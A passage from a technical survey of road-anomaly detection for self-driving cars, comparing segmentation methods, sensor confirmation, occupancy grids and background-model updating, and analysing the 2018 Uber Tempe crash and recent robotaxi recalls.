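Galesso, Argus and Brox (2022), in *Far Away in the Deep Space*, applied nearest neighbours to features from segmentation networks. Nayal, Salloum and colleagues (2025), in *Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models*, list the method's AuPRC on RoadAnomaly as 85.6% and its FPR95 as 9.8%. Other papers give a similar AuPRC, 85.4%, for RbA trained with outlier data. According to Shoeb and colleagues, the method's drawback is low resolution, which matters most for small objects.

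*Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation with Foundation Models* also tests a method without a memory. The method sorts the pretrained features of each street image into five clusters and flags a cluster if more than 30% of its pixels have a top logit below 1.5. On RoadAnomaly, its AuPRC was 50.0% and its FPR95 was 61.6%. Good features alone don't seem to be enough. A memory of ordinary streets probably explains much of the difference, although the two methods also use different networks.

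The same paper gives results on ADE-OoD, a test built from general photo collections with more varied scenes. RbA scored 66.8% and nearest neighbours 62.4%, but RbA's FPR95 was 82%, compared with 39% for nearest neighbours. Maskomaly, which does very well on RoadAnomaly21, scored only 28.2%. DOoD (2024) trains a small diffusion network on ordinary features, so it has no memory to search. It scored slightly higher than nearest neighbours on both datasets.

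### Road against anything else

A score based only on ordinary features rises for anything unusual, including an odd but harmless patch of road. Shoeb and colleagues therefore compare two explanations for each region $x$, that it is an obstacle or that it is free road:

$$LR(x)=\frac{p_{\text{obstacle}}(x)}{p_{\text{road}}(x)}$$

If both probabilities are correct, no other test misses fewer obstacles at the same false alarm rate. This result is called the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

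The method first runs SAM, the predecessor of SAM2, on a grid of points to outline the regions in the image. It represents each region as a vector of 2,048 numbers and compares this with the vectors of 10,000 road regions and 10,000 obstacle regions, all recorded by a test vehicle in cities and on motorways. In the simplest version, it averages the region's similarity to the five nearest regions in each set. It then divides the obstacle average by the road average and labels the region an obstacle if the ratio is 1 or more.

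| Region | Similarity to stored road | Similarity to stored obstacles | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary asphalt | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
| Wet patch with reflections | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Mattress | 0.70 | 0.80 | 1.14 |

In this invented example, the wet patch looks less like stored road than the mattress does. Any threshold on road similarity that flags the mattress also flags the wet patch, while the ratio separates them. The obstacle memory need not contain a mattress, as long as the mattress resembles the stored obstacles more than it resembles road. (A ratio of similarities only stands in for a ratio of probabilities, so the lemma doesn't strictly apply to this version.)

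The cut-off of 1 ignores how rare obstacles are. Decision theory would flag a region if

$$LR(x)>\frac{P(\text{road})}{P(\text{obstacle})}\times\frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

If one region in 1,000 is an obstacle and a miss is 1,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the right-hand side is about 1. Shoeb and colleagues defend their cut-off on safety grounds, which amounts to assuming that misses are very harmful.

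On RoadObstacle21, the nearest-neighbour version had an AuPRC of 92.0% and an FPR95 of 0.2%. On LostAndFound, an average of 96% of the pixels in each object it reported belonged to real obstacles, compared with 78% for the next best method. It has no FPR95 on this dataset because SAM missed more than 5% of the obstacles, and the system treats anything SAM misses as road. SAM can miss small objects that lie between the grid points.

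The researchers also tried normalising flows, neural networks that estimate probabilities exactly. The flows separated the training regions best but did worst on new ones, with an AuPRC of 77.1% and an FPR95 of 33.7% on RoadObstacle21. For a developer with 10,000 examples of each kind, the simple search is the better choice.

### Matching pixels with descriptions

Vision-language models offer another description of the normal scene, the names of its known classes. CLIP converts both images and text into vectors, and a picture of a road should end up close to the word "road". CLIP was built for whole images, so He and colleagues train an extra module that moves each pixel's features towards the text vector of its correct class. The loss is

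$$L=-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{\cos(v_i,t_{y_i})/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{\cos(v_i,t_k)/\tau}}$$

Here, $v_i$ is the vector of pixel $i$, $t_k$ is the text vector of class $k$ and $y_i$ is the correct class. The temperature $\tau$ starts at 0.07. At that value, a class whose similarity is 0.2 higher than another's is about 17 times as probable. The method, VL-Anomaly, applies a similar loss to the region proposals of a mask-based network.

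For each pixel and known class, the software adds the network's confidence (weighted 0.7), the match between the pixel and the text (0.2) and the match between the whole image and the text (0.1). The pixel's anomaly score is one minus the highest total. The third term is the same for every pixel in the image, so it cannot locate an object by itself.

Text alignment hardly changed the scores on RoadAnomaly, but it had clearer effects on other datasets. Compared with Mask2Anomaly, on which VL-Anomaly builds, AuPRC rose from 88.7% to 95.1% on RoadAnomaly21 and fell from 93.3% to 91.0% on RoadObstacle21. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, it rose from 46.0% to 69.5%, while FPR95 worsened from 4.4% to 8.4%. He and colleagues set the three weights by hand using several datasets, which may inflate these results. VL-Anomaly also trains on pasted COCO objects, so the text does not replace outlier data.

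*Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* uses CLIP without retraining it. The method takes the region that a mask-based network labels as road, draws a polygon around it and looks for gaps inside. CLIP then compares each gap with descriptions of the 19 known classes, such as "a photo of a normal car on the road". If no description reaches 80% confidence, the method flags the gap as an anomaly.

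This raised Maskomaly's AuPRC on Fishyscapes Lost & Found from 17.2% to 67.4%. Adding general descriptions, such as "an unexpected object on the road", raised it to 75.0%. The method depends on one trained network, in which the 20th region proposal happens to cover the road. An obstacle at the road's edge may also leave a notch in the outline instead of a gap. If CLIP classifies a fallen tree as vegetation, the check discards it.

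### Naming the unknown region

*Language-Guided Open-World Anomaly Segmentation* introduces Clipomaly, which both detects unexpected objects and names them. Reichard, Brasch and colleagues (2025) fine-tune CLIP on Cityscapes and compare every pixel with the dataset's 19 class names. They convert the similarities into probabilities and use their entropy as the anomaly score.

These entropies differ very little. A pixel with a similarity of 1 to one class and 0 to the other 18 has an entropy of 2.90, and the maximum is 2.94. The software therefore rescales the values in each image to run from 0 to 1. It starts the unknown region from the most uncertain 10% of pixels and the known region from the most certain 10%, then finds a boundary between them.

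Next, it collects candidate words, either from a large dictionary or from a separate image-tagging model. With the dictionary, it picks the word whose matching pixels overlap best with the unknown region. It then adds the chosen word to the class list and segments the image again. It treats the pixels that receive the new word as the anomaly, so it needs no score threshold.

| Method, without outlier data | RoadAnomaly: AuPRC | RoadAnomaly: FPR95 |
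|---|---|---|
| Clipomaly with tagging model | 84.7% | 14.9% |
| UNO | 82.4% | 9.2% |
| Clipomaly with dictionary | 76.5% | 27.4% |
| Maskomaly | 70.9% | 11.9% |

Labelling an unexpected object accurately is useful because a car should respond differently to a plastic bag than to a mattress. Reichard and colleagues argue that false alarms are less critical in their system because the wrongly flagged pixels still get a meaningful label. That is true only if the car can respond appropriately to every label the system might assign.

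The fixed 10% is a bigger concern, because the first step treats the most uncertain tenth of the pixels as unknown even when the road is empty, and the naming step has to correct this. Every picture in RoadAnomaly contains an anomaly, so these results don't measure how often Clipomaly reports an anomaly on an ordinary street where there is none.

### Finding every object, then removing the known ones

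*Beyond Pixel Uncertainty* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) introduces DetSeg, which reverses the order of work. A general object detector first draws a box around every object it can find, and the software then removes the boxes that contain objects of known classes. The remaining boxes mark candidate unexpected objects.

One version uses these boxes to remove false alarms from another method's score map. It can delete the thin strips of uncertainty around cars and poles, because no unknown-object box covers them. The other version passes the boxes to a segmentation model that outlines their contents, so it doesn't need to search for a threshold. DetSeg also matches boxes between video frames using the vanishing point, where the lines of a straight road appear to meet in the distance. This smooths out detections that would otherwise change abruptly from frame to frame.

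Zhu and colleagues report that DetSeg reduced the FPR95 of earlier methods by up to 37.45%. The method can still miss an unexpected object if the detector doesn't box it or the filter mistakes it for a known class. For example, if the detector boxes 90% of unexpected objects and the filter wrongly discards 10% of those, 81% remain. A shapeless object, such as spilled gravel, is probably the hardest to box.

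### Objects a pretrained model has already seen

Reichard and colleagues list Clipomaly, which is built on CLIP, as using no outlier data. CLIP learned from 400 million captioned images, some of which surely show mattresses, so one can object that a mattress is not unknown to it and that Clipomaly has used outlier data after all. Reichard and colleagues acknowledge the web-scale pretraining but point out that it did not involve segmentation and that nobody gave the model images labelled as anomalies.

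Calling a mattress on the road "unexpected" is defensible if the word means outside the 19 known classes, even if the network saw many mattresses in bedrooms during pretraining. The pretraining probably helps, because features that already distinguish a mattress from asphalt make it easier to detect that the mattress isn't road. A nearest-neighbour detector uses features learned from web images but stores only ordinary street scenes in its memory. If the memory were filled with web images, the mattress would look normal.

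The objection does limit what we can conclude from the scores, which are weak evidence about detecting things that the pretraining images did not contain, such as a kind of vehicle that went on sale afterwards. The test pictures may also have been in the pretraining data, since Lis and colleagues collected RoadAnomaly from the web in 2019, partly from Wikimedia Commons, before CLIP existed. A fairer test would use new photographs and report results for common and rare objects separately.

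Comparisons of methods "without outlier data" are uneven because a method trained only on Cityscapes and one built on CLIP may both qualify, although CLIP was trained on a much wider range of images. This unevenness matters less to a car maker than how well a detector performs on the debris its cars are likely to encounter.

### Familiar objects in the wrong place

A scene prior can flag a fallen tree on the road as unexpected only if it models where each class normally appears. Suppose vegetation covers 15% of all pixels in street images but only 0.1% of the pixels inside traffic lanes. One measure of surprise is $-\log P(\text{class})$, which is 1.9 for vegetation anywhere in the image. Conditioning on the lane gives $-\log P(\text{class}\mid\text{lane})$, which is 6.9 for vegetation inside it.

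The position has to be relative to the road, because a control experiment by Cordts and colleagues showed that position in the image alone gives little information.

LARAD learns layout from examples in which Mu and colleagues moved background objects onto the road. Its added branch also exchanges information between neighbouring patches, so that its prediction for an object can depend on the surroundings. Without this exchange, AuPRC on RoadAnomaly fell from 94.1% to 92.3% and FPR95 rose from 4.0% to 6.1%. This supports using local context, but most anomalies in that test also look unfamiliar, so the result is little evidence that the exchange helps detect familiar objects in odd places.

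LARAD may still have trouble detecting the fallen tree. Its new proposals draw information only from patches where the best class score is below 0.9, so they cannot directly use patches that the original network labels as vegetation with a score of 0.97. Mu and colleagues give traffic cones and rubbish bins as examples. These are not among the 19 classes, so the original network is less likely to give them a high score for any class.

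In *Segmenting Objectiveness and Task-awareness Unknown Region for Autonomous Driving*, Zheng, Guo and colleagues (2025) use scene layout to filter anomalies. Their system, SOTA, multiplies the anomaly score by a road mask, which is 1 on the road and 0 elsewhere, to suppress alarms about distant buildings and roadside plants. But a mattress on the road usually leaves a hole in the mask, so this step would set the mattress's score to 0. Zheng and colleagues aim to close such holes by shrinking the mask and then expanding it, but that order removes isolated specks of road, and closing a hole requires expanding first. A later stage brings back the unfiltered score, which may recover some of these objects.

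The car may not need a layout prior if the aim is to keep the lane clear. Road inpainting and the road-against-obstacle ratio can both flag the fallen tree because it isn't road. But they would also flag an ordinary car ahead, so the system has to combine them with its list of recognised traffic.

### Data, training and time

| Method | Examples of unexpected objects | Training beyond the segmentation network | Work for each frame |
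|---|---|---|---|
| Image resynthesis | None | Generator and discrepancy network | Segment, redraw, compare |
| Nearest neighbours | None | None | Extract features, search one memory |
| Likelihood ratio | 10,000 obstacle regions | None in the nearest-neighbour version | Run SAM on a grid, search two memories |
| VL-Anomaly | Pasted COCO objects | Alignment module and text prompts | Mask-based network and CLIP |
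| Road polygon with CLIP | None | None | Mask-based network, then CLIP on each gap |
| Clipomaly | None | CLIP fine-tuned on streets | CLIP, word search, second segmentation |
| LARAD | Pasted and relocated objects | One added branch | One network with an extra branch |

Published processing times come from different graphics cards, so they are only roughly comparable. Mu and colleagues measured 0.07 seconds per frame for LARAD on an RTX 4090. They list 0.18 seconds for RbA and 0.37 for RbA combined with SOTA, both on an A100, so adding SOTA roughly doubles the time. VL-Anomaly takes 0.15 seconds on an older RTX 3090, compared with 0.12 for its baseline. At 100 km/h, a car travels about 2 metres in 0.07 seconds and 10 metres in 0.37.

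All of these cards are much more powerful than most computers in cars. Mu and colleagues leave an embedded version to future work, and Reichard and colleagues warn that their tagging model may be too computationally demanding for a vehicle. The dictionary version is lighter, but its false positive rate on RoadAnomaly is nearly twice as high.

A developer who cannot retrain the network can start with nearest neighbours if the supplier gives access to the network's features. The memory needs only images of ordinary streets, which a test fleet collects anyway. If the fleet has also recorded and labelled enough debris, the developer can build a second memory from it and compute the likelihood ratio. Running a pixel-based score alongside SAM would be sensible for small objects, so that a strip of tyre between two grid points does not count as road by default.

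## Turning anomaly scores into objects the system acts on

An anomaly score belongs to a pixel or region, but a car has to brake or steer for an object with a position, a size and a speed. The software therefore selects the relevant part of the image, applies a threshold, groups the flagged pixels and discards the smallest groups. It then checks the remaining candidates against later frames and other sensors, estimates their size and movement, and chooses a response. These steps remove false alarms, but they can also remove real objects, and some add delay.

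### The time budget

If a car travels at speed $v$, starts braking after a delay $t$ and then slows at a constant rate $a$, its stopping distance is

$$d=vt+\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

At 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s², the car travels 10 m before it brakes and 29 m while braking, about 39 m in total. The delay runs from taking the picture to applying the brakes, so each extra 0.1 s of processing adds 2 m.

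The detector has to find the object at that distance, where it may be very small in the image. An object of width $W$ at distance $d$ spans $fW/d$ pixels, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a box 30 cm wide and 30 cm high spans 15 pixels in each direction at 40 m. It covers 225 pixels, about 0.01% of a 1920 by 1080 image.

| Speed | Stopping distance | Width of the box at that distance | Area of the box |
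|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s (36 km/h) | 12 m | 49 pixels | 2,400 pixels |
| 20 m/s (72 km/h) | 39 m | 16 pixels | 240 pixels |
| 30 m/s (108 km/h) | 79 m | 8 pixels | 57 pixels |

### From a score map to candidate objects

Much of the image is irrelevant to braking, but detectors can still give high anomaly scores to areas such as trees and sky, as Gao, He and colleagues (2025) show in *Multi-modality Anomaly Segmentation on the Road*. The software can ignore these areas by processing only the road and a strip on either side.

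In the obstacle test of Chan and colleagues, the labels define the road region, and the score excludes everything outside it. A car has to find the road without labels and fill any hole that an obstacle leaves in the road mask. The strip beside the road also has to be wide enough to include things that could move onto the road. A person walking at 1.5 m/s, for example, covers 6 m in four seconds.

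The next step is to choose a threshold for the anomaly scores. Chan and colleagues' default method uses the threshold that gives the best pixel F1 on the test images, which requires the correct labels. This is fine for comparing methods, but a car maker has to choose the threshold on held-out data, meaning recordings used for neither training nor the final test. These recordings should come from the kinds of road the car will drive on.

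A car maker would probably start from an acceptable number of false alarms instead of the best F1. If it accepts one unnecessary emergency stop per 1,000 km, that is one per 500,000 frames at 20 m/s and ten frames a second. In Chan and colleagues' 2021 tests, maximised entropy, the best method on the obstacle images, produced about 150 false objects in 327 images, even after discarding small groups of pixels. At the same frame rate, that would be four or five false objects every second. Newer methods raise fewer false alarms, but the gap is so large that a car still needs further checks.

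The software then groups the flagged pixels into components. Chan and colleagues count two pixels as connected if they touch at a side or a corner, which keeps a diagonal cable one pixel wide in one piece. If only sides counted, the cable would break into single pixels, which the next step would delete.

The benchmark's default method applies a size filter that discards predicted components smaller than 500 pixels in the anomaly test and smaller than 50 in the obstacle test. Chan and colleagues based these limits on the smallest real objects in each set, and competitors may use their own.

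The 225-pixel box passes the 50-pixel filter, but the 500-pixel filter removes it, however high its anomaly score. With the larger limit, the box would first pass the filter at 27 m. A car travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) would then still hit it at about 46 km/h.

A filter that depends on distance would be safer. On a flat road, the software can estimate the distance of an object from how far below the horizon it touches the ground. To keep anything at least 20 cm wide and high, the limit would be 400 pixels at 20 m and 100 pixels at 40 m. (Hills make the distance estimate less reliable.)

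Some benchmarks also leave small objects out of the test data. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* found many very small obstacles in its source datasets and removed those under 100 pixels from one dataset and under 225 pixels from two others. The 30 cm box is right at the 225-pixel limit at 40 m, and far below both limits at the stopping distance for 30 m/s. Results on these datasets are therefore weak evidence about small debris at motorway speeds.

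### Agreement over several frames

A real obstacle stays in place while many false alarms flicker, so the software can require an object to appear in, say, three of the last five frames before confirming it. Suppose the detector flags a real box in 80% of frames and a patch of empty road in 1%. If frames were independent, the rule would confirm the box 94% of the time and the empty patch about once in 100,000.

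But a wet patch that looks like an obstacle will often look like one in the next frame too, so the real benefit is smaller. The rule also delays the response. At ten frames a second, the third frame arrives 0.2 s after the first, and by then a car at 20 m/s has travelled 4 m.

To match an object between frames, the software has to allow for the car's own movement. The matched positions form a track, which later steps use to estimate speed.

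A network can instead process several frames together. *Road Obstacle Video Segmentation* introduces CC-SAM2, which keeps the pretrained SAM2 network unchanged and trains a new output part to produce a mask for each known class. The anomaly score is high where no class has a high value. The table compares CC-SAM2 with the best single-image method for each measure. Object F1 is based on whole objects instead of pixels.

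| Dataset | FPR95: CC-SAM2 | FPR95: best single-image method | Object F1: CC-SAM2 | Object F1: best single-image method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LostAndFound (Germany) | 6.2% | 22.8% | 14.7% | 46.7% |
| SOS (Germany) | 3.7% | 7.7% | 28.1% | 32.0% |
| LidarSOD (India) | 25.6% | 26.1% | 3.3% | 14.9% |
| AsRO (China) | 3.9% | 64.6% | 0.5% | 0.5% |

CC-SAM2 has the lowest pixel false alarm rate on all four datasets, but it is worse at finding whole objects on three of them. On AsRO, which has by far the longest sequences, every tested method has an object F1 below 0.5%, so none would be usable there.

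CC-SAM2's lower false alarm rate may not come mainly from using video. An existing video version of Mask2Former had an FPR95 of 27.3% on LostAndFound, slightly worse than the single-image Mask2Anomaly. SAM2's extensive pretraining probably accounts for part of the advantage.

When the researchers increased the input from two frames to eight in a test on SOS, AuPRC fell from 65.3% to 16.9%. They suspect that the low frame rate, about three a second, caused the drop. At that rate, eight frames span more than two seconds, in which a car at 20 m/s drives about 45 m. For now, matching single-image detections from frame to frame at the camera's full frame rate seems safer.

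### Confirmation with stereo or lidar

Measuring height above the road can help with false alarms that persist from frame to frame, such as paint and wet patches.

Stereo cameras measure distance from parallax. An object at distance $d$ shifts by $fB/d$ pixels between two pictures taken side by side, where $f$ is the focal length in pixels and $B$ is the distance between the cameras. With a focal length of 2,000 pixels and cameras 30 cm apart, an object 40 m away shifts by 15 pixels.

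Suppose the cameras are 1.5 m above a flat road. Without a 30 cm box at 40 m, the line of sight through its top edge would reach the road at 50 m. Road at 50 m shifts by 12 pixels between the two pictures, but the measured shift is 15 pixels, so something is standing on the road. At the same distance as the box, a mattress 20 cm thick gives a difference of 2 pixels, and flat paint gives none. At 80 m, the difference for the box is only 1.5 pixels, so small errors in matching the pictures become a problem.

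Lidar also works in the dark, but it returns few points from distant objects. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and vertically, they are 14 cm apart at 40 m, so only about four of them hit the box. These points can confirm that something is there but give little information about what it is.

Mosco, Fusaro and Pretto (2026), in *Learning to Identify Out-of-Distribution Objects for 3D LiDAR Anomaly Segmentation*, compute an anomaly score for each lidar point. Their method, LIDO, learns a typical feature vector for every known class and needs no examples of unexpected objects. It combines three signs that a point is unfamiliar:

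$$s=\frac{1}{2}\left(s_{\text{distance}}\,s_{\text{entropy}}+s_{\text{length}}\right)$$

The first term multiplies how much the point's features differ from those of every known class by how spread out the class probabilities are. The software rescales this product to between 0 and 1. The second term uses the length of a separate feature vector. Training makes this vector long for known classes, so a short one suggests that the point may belong to an unknown object.

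Mosco and colleagues tested LIDO on STU, a dataset of lidar and camera sequences with labelled anomalies that Nekrasov, Burdorf and colleagues (2025) presented in *Spotting the Unexpected (STU)*. On the test set, LIDO had an average precision (equivalent to AuPRC) of 15.0% and an FPR95 of 34.3%, compared with 5.2% and 58.1% for an ensemble of networks.

LIDO was also much faster, taking 38 ms per scan compared with 287 ms for the ensemble when its networks ran in parallel. A car moving at 20 m/s travels 0.8 m while LIDO processes a scan and 5.7 m while the ensemble does.

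On real scans from a 32-beam lidar with synthetic objects added to the road, however, LIDO's average precision was 6.8%, compared with 18.3% for the ensemble. Its ordinary segmentation of these scans was also less accurate than a standard network's, with an overlap of 60.6% compared with 72.8%. Mosco and colleagues attribute the low precision in these tests mainly to the rarity of anomalous points and to networks that confuse similar surfaces or perform poorly on sparse, distant points.

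LIDO's FPR95 of 34% is too high for the system to brake on LIDO's output alone. Checking whether the lidar points lie above the road surface may be enough to confirm a camera detection.

Requiring a second sensor to confirm an obstacle can also cause misses. Suppose the camera finds 90% of obstacles and the lidar finds 70%, independently of each other. If the car requires both, it finds 63%. If it accepts either, it finds 97%, but with more false alarms. A sensible compromise is to slow down gently when one sensor detects an obstacle and brake hard when both do. If there are too few lidar points to confirm or rule out an obstacle, the car shouldn't treat that as evidence of a clear road.

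### Occupancy grids

An occupancy grid marks space as filled without naming what fills it. The software divides the area around the car into cells, perhaps 20 cm wide, and stores the probability that each cell contains something. Every sensor reading changes the odds:

$$\text{new odds}=\text{old odds}\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here, $p$ is the probability that the cell is filled, judging by the new reading alone. Each cell's probability starts at 50%. If each lidar reflection from the cell gives $p=0.7$, one raises the probability to 70% and three raise it to 93%. A beam that passes through the cell lowers the probability. Cells hidden behind an object get no readings and stay at 50%, so the grid also shows which areas are unknown.

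A mattress, a fallen tree and a parked car all appear in the grid as filled cells in the lane. The self-driving car can avoid them without recognising them, which makes the grid a good safeguard against errors in the list of known classes.

A plastic sheet can fill grid cells just as a concrete block does, and an object only a few centimetres high may fall into the same cell as the road surface. A basic grid also stores no movement, so it shows where a pedestrian is but not where they are going. More advanced grids store a speed for each cell.

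Some networks now predict occupancy and class together, which brings back the problem of unfamiliar objects. *ReinSeg* (2026), a paper on 3D road anomalies, cites two attempts, from 2025 and 2026, to address this problem.

### Size, movement and response

The software can calculate an object's real size from its distance and its size in pixels. Fifteen pixels at 40 m correspond to 30 cm, and a 10% error in the distance causes a 10% error in the size.

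Speed is harder to measure. Suppose each position is typically wrong by 20 cm. A speed calculated from two positions 0.1 s apart then has a typical error of 2.8 m/s, about twice walking pace. If the positions are one second apart, the error falls to 0.3 m/s. Software that discards a track therefore loses its best evidence about where the object is going.

The car's response should depend on the strength of the evidence and the likely harm from hitting or avoiding the object. A weak detection far ahead may justify slowing down while the car gathers more evidence. Slowing from 20 to 15 m/s shortens the stopping distance from 39 m to 24 m, so the car can wait until the object is closer and easier to identify.

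### The 2018 crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself at about 45 mph (72 km/h) in Tempe, Arizona. A woman was pushing a bicycle across the road, away from any crosswalk. The car hit her at 39 mph (63 km/h) and killed her. The US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her and what movement it predicted.

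| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None, not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Static, not in the car's path |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Static, not in the car's path |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the left lane |
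| 2.6 | Bicycle | Static, not in the car's path |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Static, partly in the car's path |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

The software could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other", which meant unknown. The class helped determine the object's goal, the movement the software expected of it. For example, the software normally expected a vehicle in a traffic lane to continue along that lane. An "other" object received no goal. The software treated it as static and ignored it as an obstacle unless it was directly in the car's path.

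Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using its tracking history. When "other" became "vehicle" at 4.2 s, the software had no earlier positions to use and predicted that the object would stay where it was. By 3.9 s it had a short history again, but it predicted that vehicles would follow their lanes. It therefore predicted that the woman, who was walking across the road, would move along the lane next to the car's. Her class then changed again, and the software stopped using that short history too.

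The software never classified her as a pedestrian. Doing so might not have been enough, because the software didn't assign an explicit goal to pedestrians away from a crosswalk either. To predict that they would cross, it had to rely on their observed speed and keep classifying them as pedestrians.

At 3.9 s, the car was about 74 m from the point of impact, nearly twice the 39 m stopping distance calculated earlier. Uber also capped the rate at which braking could increase at 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car needs 1.4 s to reach 7 m/s², and its stopping distance from 20 m/s grows to about 52 m, which is still less than the 74 m available.

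At 1.5 s before impact, the software planned to steer around the object. By 1.2 s this was no longer possible, and avoiding a collision would have required harder braking than the design allowed. The software then suppressed braking for one second. This delay was meant to give the software time to check the hazard and find another path, or the operator time to take over, but no alert sounded when it began. Uber told the NTSB that it had introduced the delay because false alarms might cause extreme manoeuvres.

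The suppression ended 0.2 s before impact. Because the permitted braking could no longer prevent the collision, the software sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually. It was not designed to brake at the permitted maximum just to make a collision less severe.

The recorded speeds put the car about 22 m from the point of impact 1.2 s before the collision. If it had started braking then and reached a deceleration of 7 m/s² within about a third of a second, it would have hit her at roughly 37 km/h instead of 63.

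The radar had detected the woman 5.6 s before impact, but the design had no adequate response to an object whose class kept changing. An occupancy grid without speeds would have had a similar weakness, because it would have marked the space she occupied as filled, but for most of that time she was not in the car's lane.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system, rather than the software, as the probable cause. She was distracted by her phone. Contributing factors included Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators. The NTSB also found that Uber had not adequately managed the risk from the system's known limitations, including its inability to classify the pedestrian correctly and predict her path.

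NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, from the same investigation, describes an earlier incident in which an Uber test car struck a bent bollard partly in its lane. It also lists the changes Uber made after the crash. The new software kept an object's previous positions when its class changed, no longer suppressed braking in emergencies, and could brake to reduce the severity of a collision. Uber also raised the limit on how quickly braking could increase, setting it at 20 m/s³. With this limit, the stopping distance from 20 m/s is about 42 m.

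In its own simulation, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a newer version of its software. It reported that this version would have recognised the pedestrian at 88 m and started braking more than four seconds before the original time of impact. The newer version also included other changes, so the result does not isolate the effect of keeping the tracking history. Uber also reported no increase in false alarms after removing the suppression, but it was testing at no more than 25 mph at the time.

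### Poles, gates, floods and smoke

Recall filings that US robotaxi companies submit to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) describe more recent problems with detection and response. The filings usually give little detail about technical causes.

In May 2024, an empty Waymo car hit a wooden utility pole in an alley in Phoenix while pulling over at low speed. Nobody was hurt. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-049* (2024) covers 672 vehicles and states that such a collision could occur if four conditions held at once:

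- The pole was within the boundaries of the road, and the map showed no hard road edge between it and the drivable surface.
- The perception system gave the pole a low damage score.
- The pole was in the car's intended path.
- There was nothing else near the pole that the car would react to and avoid.

The second condition implies that the perception system had registered the pole. The filing doesn't define the damage score, but the name suggests an estimate of how harmful a collision would be. Such a score helps the car ignore a plastic bag, but it is dangerous if it is too low for a solid object. The map could have kept the car away from the pole only if it contained the hard edge. Waymo updated both the software and the map. It listed the cause as "not reported", so there is no public explanation of why the score was low.

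A year later, Waymo recalled the software in 1,212 vehicles after collisions with gates, chains and similar barriers. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) mentions 16 collisions between December 2022 and December 2024, none causing injuries. It attributes them to how the software detected or responded to the object, without separating the two, and again gives no underlying cause. According to KTVU's *Waymo recalls more than 1,200 self-driving cars after minor crashes* (2025), NHTSA officials said that several of the incidents they were investigating involved "clearly visible objects".

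Chains are difficult for several of the steps above, whether or not those steps contributed to Waymo's collisions. A chain 2 cm thick appears one pixel thick at 40 m with the same camera. A median filter could erase it, and lidar beams 14 cm apart could pass above and below it.

Waymo's software also had trouble responding to floods it had detected. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) states that on faster roads the car "may slow but not stop" after detecting a flooded lane that might be impassable. NHTSA (2026) lists 3,791 affected units.

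In July 2026, Zoox recalled 105 vehicles whose software, according to its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke" in some situations. On 20 June, an empty Zoox robotaxi had come upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene with no cones around it. The car drove into the scene, braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It then reversed with guidance from a remote operator. Zoox released a software update on 15 July. The report does not identify a technical cause.

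NHTSA had already raised the wider problem of robotaxis at emergency scenes. Engadget's *Zoox issues software recall because its robotaxis may be confused by smoke* quotes a letter from the agency's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, who rejected the idea that such scenes are rare "edge cases" and called the inability to handle them a "functional insufficiency".

Smoke has no firm outline or fixed size, so the steps that group pixels and measure objects work poorly on it. Thick smoke also hides whatever is behind it, so those cells in an occupancy grid would remain unknown. A car that slows down whenever its stopping distance extends into unknown cells could respond to smoke without recognising it.

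## Updating the prior as the scene changes

A scene prior starts to go out of date as soon as it is built. If a gantry camera's software never updates its background model, it will eventually report evening shadows, a repainted line and a new signpost as foreground, and the operator will stop looking at the alarms. If it updates the model freely, a mattress that stays in the lane becomes part of the background, and the alarm stops while the mattress is still there.

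Kentaro Toyama and colleagues described this conflict in *Wallflower* (1999), which names ten problems for background models. Five of them are about updating.

| Problem | What happens | What the operator usually wants |
|---|---|---|
| Time of day | The light changes gradually | The model follows the light |
| Light switch | The light changes at once | The model accepts the new light quickly |
| Moved object | Someone moves a chair and leaves it there | The model learns the new position |
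| Sleeping person | A person stops moving | The person stays in the foreground |
| Waking person | Something that was part of the background moves off | The model reports the object and not the gap it leaves |

The other five are waving trees, shadows, camouflage, a scene that is never empty during training, and moving objects of a single colour, whose interiors hardly change from frame to frame.

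A moved chair and a sleeping person are the hardest pair to tell apart. As Toyama and colleagues point out, both arrive, stop and stay still, so a model that uses only pixel values cannot learn the chair as part of the scene and still report the person.

Turning a light on or off is easier to recognise because it changes most of the picture at once. *Wallflower* stores several background models and swaps to a better one when this happens. That suits a room with two or three lighting states, but an outdoor scene has too many to store. The software could instead learn faster for a few seconds after a sudden change, but it would also learn anything that arrived in that time as part of the background.

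### How long a parked object stays visible

In the mixture of Gaussians, the learning rate $\alpha$ largely determines how long absorption takes. Suppose a road pixel has one dominant background state with a weight of nearly 1, and a mattress lands on it. Every later frame matches the mattress's new Gaussian, so the weights after $t$ frames are approximately

$$\omega_{\text{road}}=(1-\alpha)^t,\qquad \omega_{\text{mattress}}=1-(1-\alpha)^t$$

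With a background threshold of $T=0.7$, the road alone makes up the background while its weight is above 0.7. Once it falls to 0.7, the software has to add the mattress, which happens after

$$t=\frac{\ln T}{\ln(1-\alpha)}\approx\frac{0.36}{\alpha}\ \text{frames}$$

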